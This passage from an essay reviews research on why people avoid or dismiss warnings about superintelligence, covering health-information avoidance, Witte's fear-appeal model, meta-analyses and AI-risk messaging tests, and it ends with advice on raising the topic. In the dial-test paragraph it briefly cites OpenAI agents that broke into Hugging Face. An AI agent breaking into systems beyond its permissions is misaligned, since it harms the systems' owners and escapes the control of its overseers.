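| Cancer | 29% | 23–35% |
| HIV | 32% | 25–39% |
| Huntington's disease | 40% | 26–55% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 41% | 2–81% |

Avoidance seems to be most common for Huntington's and Alzheimer's, which nobody can cure and for which doctors have few treatments. People with diabetes, HIV or cancer can usually get more help, even when there is no cure. This matters here because most people are in a similar position with superintelligence, since they can take no treatment for it. If knowing about a danger can't help, a person gets the distress and little else. Declining to know may then be fairly sensible, so the pattern fits the judgement explanation as well as the anxiety explanation. (Bad news can still be useful for planning. A person who carries the gene for Huntington's disease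 may make different decisions about children or money.)

The pattern is less certain than the percentages make it look. The Alzheimer's figure is very imprecise because it comes from three studies with 251 participants in total. The Huntington's figure is more reliable, but its margin of error overlaps with that of the diabetes figure. The studies also covered different kinds of people and measured different behaviours, such as refusing a test, avoiding doctors and failing to return for results. The lack of good treatments is a plausible reason for the differences, but these studies didn't isolate its effect.

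Offer and colleagues found no overall link between feeling threatened and avoiding information, although there should be one if fear were the main cause. The average correlation across 19 estimates was 0.00, with individual studies ranging from −0.42 to 0.28. Anxious people did avoid information slightly more (0.14), but other correlations were stronger. People avoided information more if they felt overloaded with it (0.26), and less if they trusted the medical system (−0.25) or felt able to manage their health (−0.28). The strongest correlation, based on only three studies, was with fear of stigma (0.36). Applied to AI, distrust fits the judgement explanation, and fear of what others will think resembles the social pressure that kept Latané and Darley's students in a smoky room. These correlations don't prove causes, but they suggest that fear is one reason among several.

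The same person may avoid painful news one day and look for it the next. *The pain of suspecting and the comforts of knowing the worst* (Shani and Zeelenberg, 2026) reviews research on both and argues that people avoid or seek information to manage their emotions. According to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *TAU study*, many people would rather not check medical results before a holiday or look at their investments while the market is falling. At other times they seek distressing news that is of no use to them, because uncertainty has become harder to bear than the truth. The Jerusalem Post reports that the researchers say the choice depends on whether a person can bear the uncertainty and whether they can bear the truth.

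So a man might change the subject when his daughter mentions superintelligence at dinner, then read about it alone at two in the morning. She would think he wasn't interested. Jo described both habits among patients with AI anxiety, and this account explains how one person could have both. But it is a review, not a new experiment, and it can explain either behaviour after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to measure how well people tolerate uncertainty and bad news before exposing them to either.

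### Witte's model

A fear appeal is a message meant to change people's behaviour by describing the harm they will suffer if they don't change it. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed a two-stage model, the extended parallel process model, to explain why such messages move some people to act and make others turn away.

The listener first judges the threat. The Communication Initiative's *Use of Fear Appeals in Public Health Campaigns and in Patient/Provider Encounters* divides this judgment into whether the harm is serious and whether it can happen to the listener. Someone who thinks it isn't serious or won't happen to them has no reason to consider the message further, so they feel little fear and do nothing.

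A listener who answers yes to both becomes afraid, then judges whether a protective action exists, whether it works and whether they can carry it out. Psychologists call the belief that the action works "response efficacy" and the belief that one can carry it out "self-efficacy". If both are high, the listener tries to control the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. If either is low, the danger seems beyond control, so the listener tries to control the fear instead.

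| Perceived threat | Perceived efficacy | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High or low | No response |
| High | High | Action against the danger |
| High | Low | Denial, avoidance or anger at the message |

The idea that fear can make people defensive is older than Witte's model. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three reactions that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953. People stopped paying attention, became aggressive towards the speaker, or protected themselves by forgetting the message, losing interest or playing down the threat. Advocates who talk about AI extinction report nearly all of these. But people also stop paying attention when they are bored or unconvinced.

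Suppose a hospital cleaner called Maria hears about the singularity from her brother. In one version, he tells her that within ten years companies may build machines they can't control, that everyone could die, her children included, and that nobody knows how to prevent it. In the other, he says all this but adds that her representative will soon vote on a bill requiring companies to pass independent safety tests. He explains how the tests could stop a dangerous system from being released, says the representative is undecided and counts calls from voters, and gives her the number.

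If Maria believes the danger is real and close, the model predicts that the first version will make her deny it or change the subject, while the second may get her to ring. If she thinks AI is a chatbot that gets her shift times wrong, she will be indifferent to both. The model is therefore compatible with all three explanations of dismissal. Her indifference could come from judgement or remoteness, while denial after a fright is close to the anxiety explanation.

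Witte's model fits this case only approximately, however, because it is about fear of a particular danger. If Maria is upset that a machine might outdo people at everything, her brother can't suggest anything she could do about it. Safety tests might keep her alive, but they wouldn't make humans the cleverest beings on Earth again.

### What happens when messages frighten people

Frightening messages usually work, though modestly. This is the main result of *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who saw a frightening message with those of people who saw a milder one or none. The average difference was 0.29 standard deviations in the direction the message recommended. If people from the two groups were paired at random, the person who saw the frightening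 message would be closer to the recommendation in about 58 of 100 pairs.

| Messages compared | Average effect, in standard deviations | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| All frightening messages | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| On the environment or society | 0.24 | 0.02 to 0.45 |
| Very frightening against moderately frightening | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

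As Witte's model predicts, messages had about twice the effect when they included an efficacy statement. Messages without one still moved people slightly in the intended direction on average, whereas a strong version of the model predicts that frightening people without offering them a remedy will backfire. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked at many kinds of message, action and audience and found none for which fear appeals reliably made things worse. The most frightening messages also did no worse than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples allowed that comparison.

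Some experiments do seem to fit Witte's prediction. In one on bulimia, a frightening message had an effect of −0.60 when efficacy was low and 1.40 when it was high, but there were only 22 people on each side of the comparison. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which Witte wrote with Mike Allen, also found that strong fear appeals produced both useful action and defensive reactions. The two reviews are compatible if a message makes some people defensive and persuades more of the others, since an average effect of 0.21 could easily include a minority who turn away.

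That minority might consist of anxious people, as the anxiety explanation predicts. Three small experiments among the 248 samples offer some support for this. In Janis and Feshbach's 1954 study, the effect was −0.14 among people with low anxiety and −0.68 among people with high anxiety. In a 1970 study by Wheatley and Oshikawa, the corresponding effects were 0.30 and −0.14. In a 1980 study by Hill and Gardner, the effect was −0.59 among people who habitually push away threatening thoughts and 0.44 among people who dwell on them. None of these differences is large enough on its own to rule out chance, and Tannenbaum and colleagues didn't test whether the pattern holds across the literature. The pattern is still one of the few direct hints that fear makes the most fearful people reject a warning.

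The review tested terror management theory, since 89 of the samples saw messages that mentioned death. According to the theory, such messages should work badly when they ask people to give up something they take pride in, such as fast driving or a tan. The average effect of those messages was −0.11, compared with 0.48 for similar messages that didn't mention death. But the margins of error overlapped, only six samples were in the second group, and the researchers counted the prediction as unsupported. A solid result would matter a great deal here, because talk of the singularity also combines death with a threat to human pride.

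Health messages may also make fear appeals look more effective than they generally are, because people usually know what to do about the danger already. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung knows that quitting would help, even if the poster doesn't mention it. Someone warning about superintelligence is closer to having no effective action to suggest.

Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, came closer to that case by separating messages that said nothing about efficacy from those that said the recommended action was ineffective. They combined 158 comparisons covering 19,736 people. Frightening messages worked better when they said the recommended action was effective. Saying it was ineffective made no clear difference, which is another result Witte's model doesn't predict. Telling people they were capable of the action made no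 clear difference either.

Anyone warning about AI can easily assure Maria that she can make a telephone call, but it is much harder to show that the call will make her safer, and that seems to be the assurance that matters. Bigsby and Albarracín give an example of a strong message, which says that vaccination is the single most effective way to prevent tetanus, but nobody can honestly make a similar claim about a way to prevent harm from superintelligence.

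Researchers still disagree about how much self-efficacy matters. *Sixty years of fear appeal research* reviewed six earlier meta-analyses and concluded that it was especially important, more so than the threat. A 2014 meta-analysis, summarized by Bigsby and Albarracín, found an effect of 0.98 for interventions that strengthened people's belief both that the action works and that they could do it, compared with 0.38 for those that strengthened only the belief that the action works. One possible reason for the disagreement is that it is hard to convince people they can do something just by telling them so in a message.

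Persuading people is also easier than getting them to act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured what people did, and in that study the frightening version of a flipchart didn't change how many people got a tetanus vaccination.

Climate change is a better comparison for AI than tetanus, because it is a shared danger that one person can hardly affect. In *Fear Won't Do It*, O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009) ran two studies of how people respond to pictures and symbols of climate change. Frightening ones attracted attention well but were generally poor at getting people personally engaged. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a small positive effect for messages on the environment and society, but the lower limit of their estimate was barely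 above zero. Both findings can be right, because a person might agree a little more with a warning about melting ice and still feel that it has nothing to do with them. That feeling is closer to the remoteness explanation than to denial.

All these experiments have the same weakness as evidence about conversation. The participants had agreed to take part, so they sat through the message, but someone who hears it at dinner can leave after the first sentence.

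### Warnings about AI

The largest experiments on AI warnings tested a different question, whether stories about extinction distract people from harms that AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in total. Two included only Americans, and the third also included British participants. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about existential risks, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

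People who read the extinction headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than people who read nothing did. The difference on a five-point scale was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If such headlines mainly provoked denial, the readers' ratings should have been lower. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the difference was 0.31 points, but it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

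The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that just missed significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, points out that extinction stories could distract governments and funders even if they don't distract individual readers.

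Participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they read. Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs right after people read the headlines, not whether they wanted to read more or what they thought a month later. A few readers could also have become more dismissive without this showing in the averages.

Another experiment, on 1,200 Americans, varied the emotion in a message about AI catastrophe. A fearful message raised people's sense of the risk most. A hopeful one increased support for regulation most, partly by making people think that regulation would work, which fits the role of efficacy in Witte's model. Both messages also made people more likely to say they would look for information about AI risk and discuss it. These intentions are the opposite of turning away, although stating them is easier than acting on them.

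In two tests that compared warnings about different dangers, extinction motivated people least. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), by the Centre for Future Generations and two partner organisations, reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and existential risk had the least in every demographic group. In March 2026 the research organisation Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, following a plan it had published in advance. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reading about human extinction did least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100.

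These results don't show that people found extinction unbelievable or too frightening. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests three obstacles: people avoid thoughts of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they can't connect the danger to themselves. The first fits the anxiety explanation, the second is Kurzweil's complaint about straight-line forecasts, and the third fits the remoteness explanation. Ranking messages can't show which obstacle is responsible. The topics also differ in how much people can do about them, since a parent who worries about a chatbot can take away a child's phone tonight. To separate these causes, researchers would have to pair every danger with an equally useful action. The tests also came before the warnings of September 2026, when fears of extinction surged, as Brumfiel (2026) reported in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential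 threat*.

There is less evidence on who should give the warning. In an experiment on AI's environmental effects, it hardly mattered whether the messenger was a scientist or a journalist. But neither stands to gain much from alarming people, so the result may not apply to the head of an AI company. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, thinks warnings from AI company heads can double as advertising.

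Campaigners have also tried combining dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women rated messages as they heard them. The firm recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to emerging ones such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and only then to catastrophe. This worked with both sexes and both political camps. But the study didn't compare different orders in a randomised trial, so starting with extinction might have worked just as well.

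### Raising the subject with a friend or relative

The best-supported advice is to say what people can do about the danger and why it would help. Across many experiments, fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had roughly twice the effect of those that didn't. Most of these experiments were about health, though, and the messages with efficacy statements may have differed in other ways too. The speaker should spend more effort explaining why the action would work than how easy it is. It may also help to ask for a single act. In Tannenbaum's review, messages that recommended a one-time act, such as a vaccination, had an effect size of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that recommended a lasting habit. So asking people to make one telephone call is probably better than asking them to promise to follow the news about AI.

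Making the story as frightening as possible gains little. On average, very frightening messages were no more effective than moderately frightening ones, though the margin of error leaves room for a modest benefit or harm. Saying the singularity will happen very soon may not help either, since nearer dates generally didn't raise concern in Menon and Zhang's experiment.

Two fairly large tests support starting with jobs or children, but they measured willingness to act, not interest in superintelligence. A father who hears about chatbots and homework may become keen to talk only about that. Someone who wants to discuss extinction with him will have to bring it up eventually, and Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that doing so won't make him forget his other concerns about AI.

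If a friend seems reluctant to hear about the singularity, it may help to ask whether they want to, and why or why not. *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation* describes three studies in which people were more willing to learn their risk of diabetes or heart disease after thinking about why they might or might not want to know. *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation* describes three others, in which people were less likely to avoid the results of a risk calculator after researchers affirmed their self-worth. The affirmation also removed the extra reluctance people usually feel when a result might oblige them to do something unwelcome. But the disease in the calculator was fictitious, and nobody has shown that a compliment before a talk about superintelligence has the same effect.

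Choosing a good moment is common sense, and Shani and Zeelenberg's examples support it only loosely. Telling a doubtful friend that they are in denial is also unwise. The speaker can't tell whether it's true, and a friend who simply finds the forecast unconvincing will conclude that the speaker doesn't listen. Asking what they find unlikely gives them a chance to explain. This last piece of advice follows from the difficulty of telling fear from judgement, not from an experiment.

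If people respond better to a warning that comes with a remedy, speakers have a motive to exaggerate the remedy. Maria's call might affect one vote, the vote might pass the bill, and the bill might lower the risk, but every step is uncertain. Her brother could truthfully say that rules of this kind need public support and that calls are one way to show it. If he says the call will keep her children safe, she may make it and then stop worrying about a danger that is still there. She may also trust him less when she finds out he exaggerated.

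These techniques also work whether or not the warning is true. Honest doctors promoting vaccines and swindlers selling miracle cures both describe a vivid threat and then offer a remedy they say works. Becoming more willing to act doesn't tell a listener whether superintelligence is coming, so someone who wants a friend to judge the claim well should offer the reasons for doubt along with the telephone number.

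Some people will still prefer not to know. Ralph Hertwig, who worked on the study of medical avoidance, says in the Max Planck Society's *One in three people avoid information about their own health* that this may be a deliberate choice, and that people have many reasons for it. A grandfather in poor health who would rather talk about the garden loses very little by not hearing about superintelligence, but a member of parliament who avoids the subject for the same reason may leave other people exposed to a danger she could help reduce.
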